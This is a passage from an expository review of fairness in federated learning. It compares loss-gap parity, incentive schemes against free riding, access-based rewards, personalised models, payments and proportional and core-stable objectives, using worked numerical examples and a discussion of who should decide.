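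If two clients need the same model and differ only in how noisy their labels are, the shared model is already the best for both. Any change that equalises their losses therefore makes both worse off, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down.

Erraji and colleagues propose to compare each client's loss with the lowest loss it could achieve by itself, $L_k^*$:

$$r_k = F_k(w) - L_k^*$$

A client's loss gap is its final loss minus the loss it would have if it trained alone. Under loss gap parity, all clients have the same gap, so they gain or lose equally compared with training alone. Their final losses still differ as much as their standalone losses did, so a client with better data still has a lower loss. The table applies several goals to the predictable and unpredictable clients in Mohri and colleagues' example.

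| Training goal | Probability of label 1 | Predictable client's loss | Unpredictable client's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| q-FFL, $q = 5$ | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Lowest worst loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Best model for each client | 1.00 or 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | – |

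Equalising the clients' losses gives the unpredictable client its best possible model, and only the predictable client performs worse than it could. Equalising the gap between each client's loss and its lowest possible loss leaves both clients with a gap of 0.22, and the unpredictable client does slightly worse than under plain averaging.

To reduce differences between gaps, Erraji and colleagues' method, EAGLE, adds a penalty on their variance. In each round, a client's weight is

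$$1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k}(r_k - r_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose two clients have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.2 and 1.8 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, but −0.6 and 2.6 if it is 1. A negative weight means that the better-served client trains in the direction that raises its own loss. EAGLE rescales the weights to keep training stable but leaves their signs unchanged, so it can level down too.

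The experiments show both the benefit and this danger. In a synthetic test with three clients, one had two well-separated categories and the others had heavily overlapping ones. q-FFL and agnostic federated learning favoured the clients with overlapping categories and disadvantaged the one with easy data, while EAGLE kept the gaps more even. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters split very unevenly among ten clients, EAGLE with $\lambda = 1$ reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.033 to 0.020, and accuracy fell from 69.2 to 68.7 per cent. The largest gap fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but the uncertainty on each figure is more than 0.1.

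Erraji and colleagues also used DirtyMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones. They gave five clients different shares of ambiguous images, from none to all. A negative gap means the shared model outperformed the client's standalone model.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy (%) | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −0.08 | −0.88 | 88.9 | 0.081 |
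| Agnostic federated learning | −0.02 | −0.82 | 88.2 | 0.083 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.10 | −0.90 | 89.7 | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.00 | −0.51 | 84.3 | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.32 | 0.14 | 81.8 | 0.005 |

At $\lambda = 3$ the gaps were almost equal, but every client did worse than it would have by training alone. Compared with federated averaging, no tested setting both improved accuracy and made the gaps more even. Equality alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$.

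The standard of comparison, a client's best achievable loss, is also hard to measure without enough data. Erraji and colleagues estimate it by training a standalone model and testing it on held-out examples. If a hospital has only 138 X-rays, its standalone model may be poor because it lacks data, not because its cases are hard. Loss gap parity would then set a lower standard for its patients. A client that calculates its own best loss could also understate it to get a higher weight.

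### Why clients might collect less data

The technical burden falls on clients whose data a federation already has. If clients can decide how much data to collect, they may also collect less. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) analyse this using companies that develop driverless cars, which need someone to drive to collect each example. If a government required the companies to share their data, hoping for better models and fewer accidents, the companies might respond by driving less and so collecting less data.

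In the formal model, all clients want the same thing from the same kind of data, and every example is equally useful. Client $i$ pays a cost $c_i$ for each of its $m_i$ examples. Everyone receives the model trained on the full pool, so client $i$'s net benefit is

$$u_i = a\Bigl(\sum_j m_j\Bigr) - c_i m_i, \qquad a(m) = a_{\max} - 2\sqrt{k/m}.$$

Accuracy $a$ rises with the amount of data, but each extra example adds less than the one before. A client working alone stops collecting data when the next example would add less accuracy than its cost $c$. This happens at $m^* = k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$ examples, where $k$ measures the difficulty of the task.

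Suppose $a_{\max}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 1 and each of three companies has a cost of 0.000125 per example. Alone, each collects 400 examples and reaches 85 per cent accuracy. If they each kept collecting 400 and shared everything, they would have 1,200 examples and reach 89 per cent. But once the pool contains 400, no company has a reason to add to it, because the next example has the same value and cost as it did when the company worked alone and stopped at 400, so the total stays at 400 however many companies join.

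Clients usually face different data collection costs. A company that pays 0.001 per example would collect 100 examples alone and reach 75 per cent. If it joins a federation with a company that pays 0.000125, it collects nothing and gets 85 per cent, while the second company collects 400 examples and gains nothing from sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in general, only the client with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes no more than it would alone. If the task is too expensive for any client alone, nobody collects any data, even though the group could afford it together.

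Phillips, Shao and colleagues define two conditions in *One for One, or All for All* (2021). In a stable equilibrium, no client wants to cut its own data collection unilaterally, and in an envy-free one, no client wants to swap its share of the work with another's. The outcome with two companies is stable but not envy-free, because the company doing all the work would want to swap.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, accuracy shaping, ties the accuracy of the model a client receives to how much data it contributes. A client that contributes up to $m^*$ examples receives only the accuracy that its own data would give. Beyond that, each extra example raises the client's accuracy by slightly more than the example's cost, until the client qualifies for the full model. The formulas give the following results for the three equal companies, with cost and net benefit in points of accuracy.

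| Arrangement | Examples per company | Total available to each | Accuracy (%) | Cost per company | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 400 | 400 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| Full sharing, same effort as alone | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2 | 5.0 | 84.2 |
| Full sharing, effort split equally after cutting back | 133 | 400 | 85.0 | 1.7 | 83.3 |
| Accuracy shaping | 890 | 2,671 | 91.1 | 11.1 | 80.0 |

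Accuracy shaping threatens companies that contribute too little with a worse model. Every company therefore contributes enough to get the full model, and no performance gap results. But the companies are no better off than they were alone, and worse off than when they all contribute less. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the whole gain goes into better models for the companies' customers. Whether free riding counts as a failure therefore depends on whether the aim is to save the participants work or to build the best model.

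The scheme also requires knowing each client's costs and checking that its data are real. Karimireddy and colleagues extend it to cases where costs are unknown, which makes it more expensive for the organiser, but they leave data verification to future work.

Equalising methods can weaken incentives further. In the earlier q-FFL example, if the large client worked to reduce its loss from 0.5 to 0.25, its share of the weight at $q = 1$ would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. It could also gain weight by overstating its loss. Competition between clients gives them another reason to contribute less, but most earlier studies of free riding left competition out, according to *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024).

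### When clients' data differ

The prediction that almost everyone stops contributing assumes that all data are interchangeable. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) gives an example in which every client but one can collect data on two features, one that nobody else covers and one that they all need. These clients still collect the unique data but leave the shared feature to others. A hospital with an unusual scanner would also have a reason to keep contributing, since nobody else can supply the images that its own patients need.

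But differences between clients also give them a reason to leave. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the only stable arrangement is for everyone to share one model when all clients have the same small amount of data, and for everyone to train alone when all have a large amount. With the noise and heterogeneity used in their earlier example, the stable arrangement changes at ten samples per client.

Clients with plenty of data are therefore the most likely to leave, and equal treatment can make them leave sooner, as equal weights would in the two-client example. A departure can also make the model worse for those who stay, which may lead others to leave too. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) studies such "domino exits" and the tipping points at which they begin.

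### What low contributors add

Protecting small or badly served clients can also help the others, because the protected clients' data can improve the shared model for everyone. In the retinal experiment, for example, the average score of the other five clients rose when FedCE gave the outlying client more weight.

Most methods reached good accuracy on DirtyMNIST, which Erraji and colleagues attribute to clients with ambiguous digits sending updates that also help with clean ones. Under federated averaging, all five clients did better than they did alone. But the experiment didn't test how the clients with clean data would have done without the others, so it doesn't show how much the others' updates helped them.

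The benefit can also be very small, as it was for the client with 20 samples in Donahue and Kleinberg's example. Giving a weak client extra weight may then reduce the other clients' performance by more than its data improve it. Guan and colleagues' objection to protecting weak clients throughout training is consistent with this concern.

A company also has a reason to serve clients that add little. As Mohri and colleagues point out, it may train a model on some customers' data and sell the model to others who have no data or won't share theirs. Poor results for these customers hurt the company even if their data would never have improved the model.

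### Do real participants behave this way?

There is little direct evidence. Kuo and colleagues found that federated learning between organisations remains uncommon, and their interviewees named incentives, trust and doubts about model performance among the obstacles. The networks in the study rely on contracts and on having similar members, which suggests that organisations take free riding seriously but doesn't show that they would collect less data without these safeguards.

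*Revealing the Impacting Factors for the Adoption of Federated Machine Learning*, based on interviews with 13 experts from seven organisations, states that most federated learning projects never come to fruition. Projects can fail for many reasons, so this isn't evidence of free riding either. *Hospital Participation in Federated Learning* used prostate cancer data from 19 real hospitals to compare local training, federated training and free riding on the federated model. This comparison can show what a hospital would gain by free riding, but not whether it would do so. The simulated clients in earlier experiments that refused bad models or cut their contributions did so only because researchers had programmed them to.

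Experiments with people outside federated learning give mixed support. *Free-Riding in the Lab and in the Field* (2011) found that people who contributed little to a shared fund in a laboratory game were less productive in a real task that allowed free riding. The link disappeared in two versions of the task that didn't allow it. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues let people choose whether to join a group that split contribution costs equally. In theory, members would contribute fully and outsiders would free-ride, but participants' decisions didn't always match the predictions. Hospitals and companies may free-ride more than individuals because they can calculate costs more carefully, or less because they have contracts and reputations to protect.

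## Can one system reward contribution and still keep the gap small?

If clients with good data get better models, clients with poor data fall further behind and may leave. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) call this a "rich get richer" effect in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*. They propose rewarding contributors with earlier access to the shared model. Low contributors wait longer for each new version but should end up with the same model, whereas submodel rewards leave them with a worse one permanently.

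### Earlier access as a reward

The design suits clients that use the model while they collect data over a long period, such as hospitals gathering scans over several months. For them, getting the latest version sooner is valuable in itself.

Training starts with a trial period in which every client receives the latest model in every round. The server scores each client with an approximate Shapley value based on alignment and averages each client's scores over the rounds. It ends the trial when a statistical test detects no further change in the averages. In the experiments, the trial was about a fifth as long as the rest of training.

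The server then fixes the scores and starts to ration access. In each round it draws a set number of clients at random, with the same client allowed to come up twice. The probability that a single draw picks client $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\psi_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\psi_j/\beta}},$$

where $\psi_i$ is the client's contribution score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores count. The clients drawn download the latest model, train it on their new data and upload their updates. The others keep the copy they already have.

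Suppose two clients' scores differ by 0.01. At $\beta = 1/350$, a draw is 33 times as likely to pick the higher scorer as the lower one. At $\beta = 1/100$ it is 2.7 times as likely, and at $\beta = 1$ the two have almost the same chance.

A client's staleness is the number of rounds since it last downloaded the model. If $h_i$ is the probability that the server picks client $i$ at least once in a round, its expected staleness is

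$$\frac{1-h_i}{h_i}.$$

With 30 equal clients and 12 draws per round, each client is about two rounds behind on average. A client with a tenth of that chance per draw would be about 24 rounds behind. Lin and colleagues divide by $h_i^2$ instead of $h_i$, which overstates staleness because the probabilities in their sum don't add up to one. Both formulas rank the clients in the same order, so a client with a higher score still waits less.

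Every client can catch up because its chance of selection is never zero and the shared model eventually stops improving, after which a copy from 24 rounds ago is about as good as a new one. Lin and colleagues prove that all clients reach the best model in the same time, up to a constant factor, provided the lowest contributor's expected staleness is at most a constant multiple of the time the shared model needs. The lowest contributor could still take several times as long as the highest.

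The trial period is meant to prevent early errors from becoming permanent. In one test, ten clients had equally good data, and the server updated their chances of selection starting in the first round. Their scores should have stayed level but drifted steadily apart, and their models became unequal too. The server could rescore only the clients it had selected, so chance differences at the start persisted.

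### What 30 clients received

Lin and colleagues tested the design with 30 clients on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, images of colorectal tissue, stock-market orders and electricity demand. They divided each dataset at random, then made some clients' data worse, for example by adding noise to up to 90 per cent of a client's examples. They measured contribution fairness by the correlation between a client's noise level and its model's loss, so a high value means clients with cleaner data had better models.

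The next table shows results with noisy inputs and $\beta = 1/150$. Accuracy is averaged over all rounds, so early access raises it, and the figures are lower than final accuracy. GoG ("game of gradients") is an earlier method that also selects high contributors more often but has no trial period.

| Method | MNIST: lowest client (%) | MNIST: highest client (%) | MNIST: correlation | Tissue: lowest client (%) | Tissue: highest client (%) | Tissue: correlation |
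|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 27.9 | 57.1 | – | 13.1 | 26.6 | – |
| Federated averaging | 47.8 | 48.7 | −0.02 | 25.0 | 25.8 | 0.14 |
| q-FFL | 10.1 | 10.1 | −0.02 | 10.1 | 10.1 | −0.24 |
| CGSV | 43.7 | 49.1 | 0.56 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 0.42 |
| GoG | 55.3 | 58.8 | 0.55 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 0.19 |
| Lin and colleagues | 60.3 | 61.3 | 0.65 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 0.56 |

On both datasets, the lowest client under the new design did better than the highest client did alone. The highest client also gained, whereas under federated averaging it lost about eight points on MNIST. But the reward for contribution was small, since only one percentage point separated the highest and lowest clients on MNIST.

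Part of the advantage over federated averaging may come from the trial period, when all 30 clients trained in every round, while federated averaging used 40 per cent of them per round throughout. On electricity demand, the new design's error was about a tenth of every other method's, and earlier downloads alone are unlikely to explain that difference. The correlation was also less dependable when clients had different amounts of data. It was 0.79 on MNIST but close to zero on the stock-market and electricity data.

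q-FFL ended up no better than guessing on MNIST, which made its clients perfectly equal. Lin and colleagues blame noise, because q-FFL gives more weight to clients with high losses and those were the clients with the noisiest data. That risk is real, but it can't explain this collapse. They set $q$ to 0.1, at which a client with twice the loss gets only 7 per cent more weight. q-FFL also reached just 11 per cent on MNIST when clients differed only in the amount of data. A badly chosen step size seems more likely.

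### Where the trade-off appears

Changing $\beta$ shows how much rewarding contribution trades off against keeping the gap small. The table gives the correlation, followed by the standard deviation of the clients' accuracy in percentage points.

| $\beta$ | MNIST, noisy images | MNIST, wrong labels | Tissue, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 0.642; 0.95 | 0.713; 0.18 | 0.516; 0.32 |
| 1/150 | 0.647; 0.22 | 0.678; 0.08 | 0.557; 0.14 |
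| 1/100 | 0.705; 0.11 | 0.657; 0.05 | 0.312; 0.12 |
| 1/50 | 0.641; 0.06 | 0.427; 0.02 | 0.282; 0.08 |
| 1/10 | 0.120; 0.05 | 0.015; 0.03 | 0.018; 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.171; 0.04 | −0.180; 0.03 | 0.082; 0.06 |

With noisy MNIST images, raising $\beta$ from 1/350 to 1/100 improved both measures: the correlation rose from 0.642 to 0.705, and the standard deviation fell from 0.95 points to 0.11. Beyond 1/50, the correlation collapsed while the standard deviation hardly changed. With wrong labels, the correlation fell with nearly every increase in $\beta$. On the tissue images, it dropped sharply between 1/150 and 1/100. A federation would therefore have to tune $\beta$ for its own data.

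Every spread in the table is below one point, whereas clients training alone on the noisy MNIST images had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The trade-off concerns small differences between copies of one good model, but final accuracy can vary more. On tissue images with wrong labels, its standard deviation across clients was still 2.3 points at $\beta = 1/150$, so some clients hadn't caught up after 150 rounds.

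The experiments also tested every client's model on data pooled from all the clients, so they measure whether clients have equally good copies of the model, not whether it suits each client's own data. In a further test, Lin and colleagues gave each client only two of the ten image categories. The highest accuracy any client reached on MNIST was 69 per cent, down from 75 per cent when clients had all ten. Lin and colleagues did not report the other clients' accuracies in this test, so the gap caused by differences in clients' data remains untested.

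Heterogeneity could also undermine the scores. Selected clients help train the model, so high scorers influence it more and get it earlier. This helps when a low score reflects noisy data. But honest clients with unusual data also score low on alignment, and they would get late copies of a model they did little to shape.

### Honest clients and stable data

The design assumes that each client's data distribution stays the same over time. If the distribution kept changing, the latest model would always have an advantage, and low contributors would never catch up. Lin and colleagues leave that case for future work.

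They also assume that clients follow the rules. The server stops scoring after the trial, so a client could contribute well during the trial and upload zeros afterwards. Lin and colleagues argue that hospitals and companies would avoid this to protect their reputations, and that a client can't know when the trial will end. In their test, the top contributor guessed the end of the trial and stopped contributing at that point. Its loss was between 0 and 8 per cent higher than if it had kept contributing, which is a weak deterrent if training is expensive.

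### A separate model for each client

Waiting times affect when a client gets the shared model but not how well the model fits the client's data. Personalisation addresses the fit by combining the clients' work differently for each client. This could matter for clients like the outlier in the retinal experiment. FedCE gave that client extra weight but still left it more than 22 points below its standalone model.

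Donahue and Kleinberg analyse a version in which each client gets its own weighted average of everyone's estimates. In the two-client example, the small client has 6 samples, the large one has 20, the sampling noise $\mu$ is 10 and the heterogeneity $\sigma^2$ is 1. The small client's error is lowest when its own data have a weight of 0.60, and the large client's when its own data have a weight of 0.88. A single shared estimate can't satisfy both, but two separate ones can:

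$$err_S = 10\left(\frac{0.60^2}{6} + \frac{0.40^2}{20}\right) + 2 \times 0.40^2 = 1.00$$

$$err_L = 10\left(\frac{0.88^2}{20} + \frac{0.12^2}{6}\right) + 2 \times 0.12^2 = 0.44$$

With one shared estimate weighted by data size, the two clients' errors were 1.57 and 0.49. Separate models lower both errors and shrink the gap between them from 1.08 to 0.56.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger partners. The small client's standalone error is 1.67 throughout.

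| Large client's samples | Small client's error: shared | Small client's error: separate | Large client's error: shared | Large client's error: separate | Gap: shared | Gap: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.491 | 0.440 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.96 | 0.251 | 0.234 | 1.48 | 0.72 |

The small client did worse as its partner collected more data when the two shared an estimate, but it does slightly better when each has its own, because the extra data reduce noise without pulling the small client's estimate away from its true value. Both clients gain even at 40 samples, where no single shared estimate could benefit both.

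The general formula for the best weight on client $j$'s own data is

$$v_j = \frac{1 + \sigma^2\sum_{i \ne j} 1/V_i}{1 + V_j\sum_{i \ne j} 1/V_i}, \qquad V_i = \sigma^2 + \frac{\mu}{n_i}.$$

Substituting it into the error formula gives a simple result:

$$err_j = v_j \cdot \frac{\mu}{n_j}$$

A client's error is its standalone error multiplied by $v_j$, the weight on its own data. $V_j$ is always larger than $\sigma^2$, so $v_j$ is below 1 and every client does better than it would alone. Smaller clients have a smaller $v_j$ because they have more to gain from others' data. This gives Donahue and Kleinberg's theorem that with the best separate models, a smaller client's error is never more than proportional, so $\alpha \le 1$. With a shared model, they could guarantee this only if no client would do better alone. With the best separate models, the gap between two clients' errors is also always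 smaller than if each worked alone.

Separate models still reward contribution. When the large client raises its samples from 20 to 40, its error falls from 0.44 to 0.23. A client with no data could only use the large client's estimate and would have an error of 2.50, against 1.00 with 6 samples. Free riding is therefore less attractive when a client needs its own data to tailor the model. But the reward is less than proportional, since the large client has 3.3 times as much data as the small one, while the small client's error is only 2.3 times as high.

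Personalisation has drawbacks too. The server has to estimate the noise and the heterogeneity to choose the weights, and a client with few samples provides little data for this. The server also has to build a model for every client, and it has to see each client's estimate separately, which conflicts with secure aggregation.

The theorem's guarantee covers averages and linear regression but not neural networks. In the simulation of blood-donor centres, for instance, adapted models left one centre slightly worse off. A tailored model may also do badly if a client's patients or equipment change.

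### Paying contributors in money

A federation can avoid the conflict by giving everyone the same model and rewarding contributors with something else, such as money. It could then choose aggregation weights only to make the model perform evenly across clients. If hospitals P, Q and R divided a fund of €36,000 in proportion to their Shapley values of 13, 13 and 10, they would receive €13,000, €13,000 and €10,000, and the model would be unaffected.

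Payment can also make equal treatment acceptable to a client that would otherwise leave. With equal weights in the two-client example, both clients have an error of 1.04. That is 0.63 lower than the small client would have working alone, and 0.54 higher than the large client would. Suppose each client values a 0.1 reduction in its error at €10,000. The small client's gain is then worth €62,500, and the large client's loss is about €54,200. If the small client paid the large one €58,000, both would be better off than working alone, with no performance gap.

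A payment between the clients works only if the small client gains more from equal weights than the large client loses. If the large client had 40 samples, it would lose about €72,900 and the small client would gain €68,800, so no payment between them could leave both better off. The payment would also come from the client with less data, which may be the poorer one. An outside funder could solve both problems.

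Lin and colleagues see two obstacles to paying clients in money, besides the lack of an obvious source of funds. It is unclear what a model update is worth, and clients would not learn what they had earned until the end of training, which may take an indefinite time. For these reasons, they chose to reward clients with access to the model instead.

Auctions let clients name a price. In *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning*, Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023) describe an auction called FMore. The server invites bids, clients decide whether to bid based on their resources and expected costs, and the server uses a scoring rule to choose a fixed number of winners. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe schemes that choose and pay clients based on both reputation and bids, within a limited budget. They add that incentives can improve the model by attracting more clients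 and reducing dropout.

But an auction that selects participants also determines whose data the model learns from. Organisers tend to choose clients with plenty of good data, and Xu, Nanda and Liang warn that the model then comes to reflect those clients. Payments can keep contribution-based fairness separate from cross-client fairness only if a client can go unpaid and still take part in training.

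### Proportional fairness and core stability

A federation that can neither pay its members nor give them separate models has to compromise within one shared model. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) bases that compromise on relative changes. Suppose a change to the model raises one client's accuracy from 40 to 42 per cent and lowers another's from 80 to 78. The first client gains 5 per cent of what it had and the second loses 2.5 per cent, so the average relative change is positive and the new model counts as an improvement. An outcome is proportionally fair if no alternative to it would produce a positive average relative change.

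Their method, PropFair, defines a client's utility as $M - F_k(w)$, where $F_k(w)$ is its loss and $M$ is a constant larger than the losses. It then maximises

$$\sum_k p_k \log\bigl(M - F_k(w)\bigr),$$

which amounts to maximising a weighted product of the utilities. The economist John Nash proposed this kind of product as a solution to bargaining problems. A very low utility for any one client makes the whole product small, so the method can't neglect a client completely. If a client's loss comes close to $M$, PropFair replaces the logarithm with a straight line to keep training stable.

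In each step, a client's effective weight is proportional to $p_k/(M - F_k)$. In the earlier q-FFL example, the large client has 80 per cent of the data and a loss of 0.5, and the small client has 20 per cent and a loss of 1. The small client's weight rises from 20 to 27 per cent with $M = 2$, and to 60 per cent with $M = 1.1$. With a very large $M$, the method becomes ordinary federated averaging.

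Zhang and colleagues compared PropFair with federated averaging and three methods that protect badly served clients. On CIFAR-10, switching from PropFair's model to another method's lowered clients' accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 13 per cent in relative terms. PropFair also gave the best results for the worst tenth of clients, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had only ten clients each, so that tenth was a single client. It didn't always have the highest average accuracy.

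PropFair therefore offers a mild form of cross-client fairness. It gives every client the same model, and contribution enters only through $p_k$, usually the client's share of the data. Despite its name, it doesn't require clients' errors to be in proportion to their contributions, as Donahue and Kleinberg's definition does.

Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, start from the question of whether a group of clients would want to break away. A model $w$ is core-stable if no group $S$ of the $n$ clients could find another model $w'$ for which

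$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(w') \ge u_i(w) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. Here $u_i$ is a client's utility, again a constant minus its loss. Two of four hospitals could object only if each of them could at least double its utility. A single hospital could object only if it could more than quadruple its own.

This guarantee is much weaker than individual rationality. With four clients, each is guaranteed only a quarter of its best possible utility, and with 20 clients only a twentieth. So a core-stable model can be worse for a client than the one it would train alone. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) uses a stricter test, under which a group can object if leaving would lower every member's error, even slightly. In Donahue and Kleinberg's setting, a federation of all clients passes this test if no client has more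 than $\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, which is ten in the example. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Chaudhury and colleagues argue for core stability mainly because it resists bad data. In their example, three clients have equal amounts of data, but no model works well for the third. Under one model the losses are 1, 1 and 1,000, and under another they are 10, 10 and 900. Both federated averaging and a rule that protects the worst-served client select the second model, which makes two clients' losses ten times larger to reduce the third's by 10 per cent.

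They conclude that the second model isn't core-stable, because the first two clients would break away. Under their definition, this holds only if the constant in those clients' utilities is at most 28. If it were 1,000, their utilities would be 999 under the first model and 990 under the second, and they would seem to have almost no reason to object. The protection against bad data works only if the designers scale each client's utility to the losses that client could realistically suffer.

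Their method, CoreFed, finds a core-stable model by maximising the product of all the utilities, so it has the same aim as PropFair with equal values of $p_k$. The reason this works is short. If the losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, then at the maximum every alternative model $w'$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(w')}{u_i(w)} \le n.$$

If a group $S$ could object, each member's ratio would be at least $n/|S|$, and at least one would be higher. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible. Linear and logistic regression meet the condition, but neural networks don't, so for them Chaudhury and colleagues prove only an approximate result within a limited range of models. In their experiments, CoreFed was about as accurate as federated averaging.

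The following table applies both objectives to the two-client example, with $M = 4$.

| Arrangement | Weight on large client's data | Small client's error | Large client's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | – | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Shared, weighted by data size | 0.77 | 1.57 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| PropFair, $p_k$ by data size | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| CoreFed | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
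| Separate models | 0.40 and 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Both methods reduce the gap but leave the large client worse off than it would be alone, slightly under PropFair and clearly under CoreFed. Neither uses a client's standalone error as its baseline, so neither can detect when a client has a reason to leave. Chaudhury and colleagues also offer a weighted version of CoreFed for clients of different importance. A federation could base those weights on contribution, but that would bring back the conflict over influence.

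### Extra weight for clients that are rarely present

*CoRe-Fed* claims to bridge "collaborative" fairness and fairness in how the model represents each client's data. It pulls the features that each client's model extracts towards a common average, and sets each client's aggregation weight in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{f_i}\right)^{\gamma} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\rho_i}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part, $\rho_i$ is its alignment, and $\gamma$ and $k$ control how much each factor counts.

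Low participation can outweigh poor alignment. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, a perfectly aligned client that takes part in every round scores 0.88, while a client that takes part in one round out of five, with features at right angles to the average, scores 1.12. This protects phones that are often offline, but it is an odd way to reward contribution, since a client that participates more often gets less weight in each round it joins.

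Whether a client can gain influence by skipping rounds depends on $\gamma$. If two clients are equally well aligned, their total influence over many rounds is roughly proportional to $f_i^{1-\gamma}$, ignoring the server's reuse of old updates. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a client that attends every round has more than twice the total influence of one that attends a fifth of them. At $\gamma = 2$, the client that attends a fifth of the rounds has five times the total influence of the one that attends every round.

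*CoRe-Fed* reports accuracy of 86.1 per cent with $\gamma = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, and 86.8 per cent with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 2$. The paper warns that a high $\gamma$ can bring outdated updates into the model, but both settings differed between the two results, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

The full *CoRe-Fed* method reached 72.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.1 for the best of five other methods, and 89.1 against 88.4 on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate test with ten clients, accuracy varied little between them. These results support it as a method for cross-client fairness. But every client gets the same model, and the paper doesn't measure whether clients who contribute more receive more, so its "collaborative" fairness isn't contribution fairness in the usual sense.

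## Which kind of fairness should a group choose, and who should decide?

Whether a federation should reward contribution or aim for equal performance is partly a moral question that depends on why some clients have less to contribute. Donahue and Kleinberg illustrate this with two hospitals, A and B. If A has less data because it is poor, perhaps through past or continuing discrimination, they consider it reasonable to bring the two hospitals' error rates together. They add that it may sometimes be desirable for A to have the lower error, to begin compensating for its lack of resources. But if the hospitals are equally wealthy, and B has more data because it spent a much larger share of its budget on collecting them, equal error rates would not reward B's effort.

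The two cases differ in how much control A had over its data. A similar distinction underlies luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they couldn't control, but may be worse off because of their own choices. Donahue and Kleinberg don't recommend either principle for federations in general.

It is hard to tell effort from wealth. Suppose A has a budget of €1 million and spends 5 per cent of it on collecting images, while B has €10 million and spends 1 per cent. If every image costs the same, B contributes twice as many, but A spends five times the share of its budget. Counting images would reward B more, although a group that wanted to reward effort would favour A.

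The effort argument also applies better to hospitals than to their patients. If A's managers neglected to collect data, its patients had no say in that, yet a less accurate model would misdiagnose more of them. The federation could instead reward B with money and give A's patients the best model available. Giving A a worse model is easier to defend if no other incentive works, because future patients everywhere may get a worse model if hospitals see no reason to collect data.

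### Three harder cases

A clinic for a rare disease may be well funded and diligent and still have few patients. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* reports that small patient numbers and wide geographic spread hold back research on rare cancers. Genetic profiling is also splitting common cancers into rarer ones, so more clinics may end up with few patients. The clinic can't control how many patients it has, which is a reason to choose equal performance. It may also have a strong claim based on contribution, because no other client can supply its cases. If contribution were measured in a way that credited those cases, both principles would favour the clinic. But if the disease is hard for any model to diagnose, equalising accuracy could mean making the model worse for other clients without helping the clinic.

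A hospital with poor equipment has a similar moral claim, but its data may be much less useful. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that models often perform poorly in new hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. This is a reason to include such hospitals. But if their images are blurred, giving them a larger aggregation weight could harm the shared model and do little for their own patients. A better scanner or a separately adapted model would probably help more.

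The third case is a bank that has millions of fraud records because it dominates its market. A small rival couldn't match that number through effort, and giving the dominant bank a better model would strengthen its position, so the moral case for rewarding it is weak. But the bank can leave, and the others may need its data. They could offer it just enough to make staying worthwhile, which may be much less than a reward proportional to its records.

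### What client-level measures can miss

Taik and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat fairness as a property of the exchange between server and clients. On a phone, the person who supplies the data usually also uses the model, but when the client is a hospital, the model affects its patients and doctors. Suppose a hospital's model is right for 94 per cent of the 900 patients in one group and 54 per cent of the 100 in another. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. If the model at a second hospital is right for 90 per cent of patients in each group, comparing the two hospitals' overall accuracy would show no gap.

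They also argue that contribution scores undervalue rare data, which can further disadvantage the clients that hold it. As the retinal experiment showed, this depends on the measure, so a federation can avoid some of the harm by choosing a suitable one.

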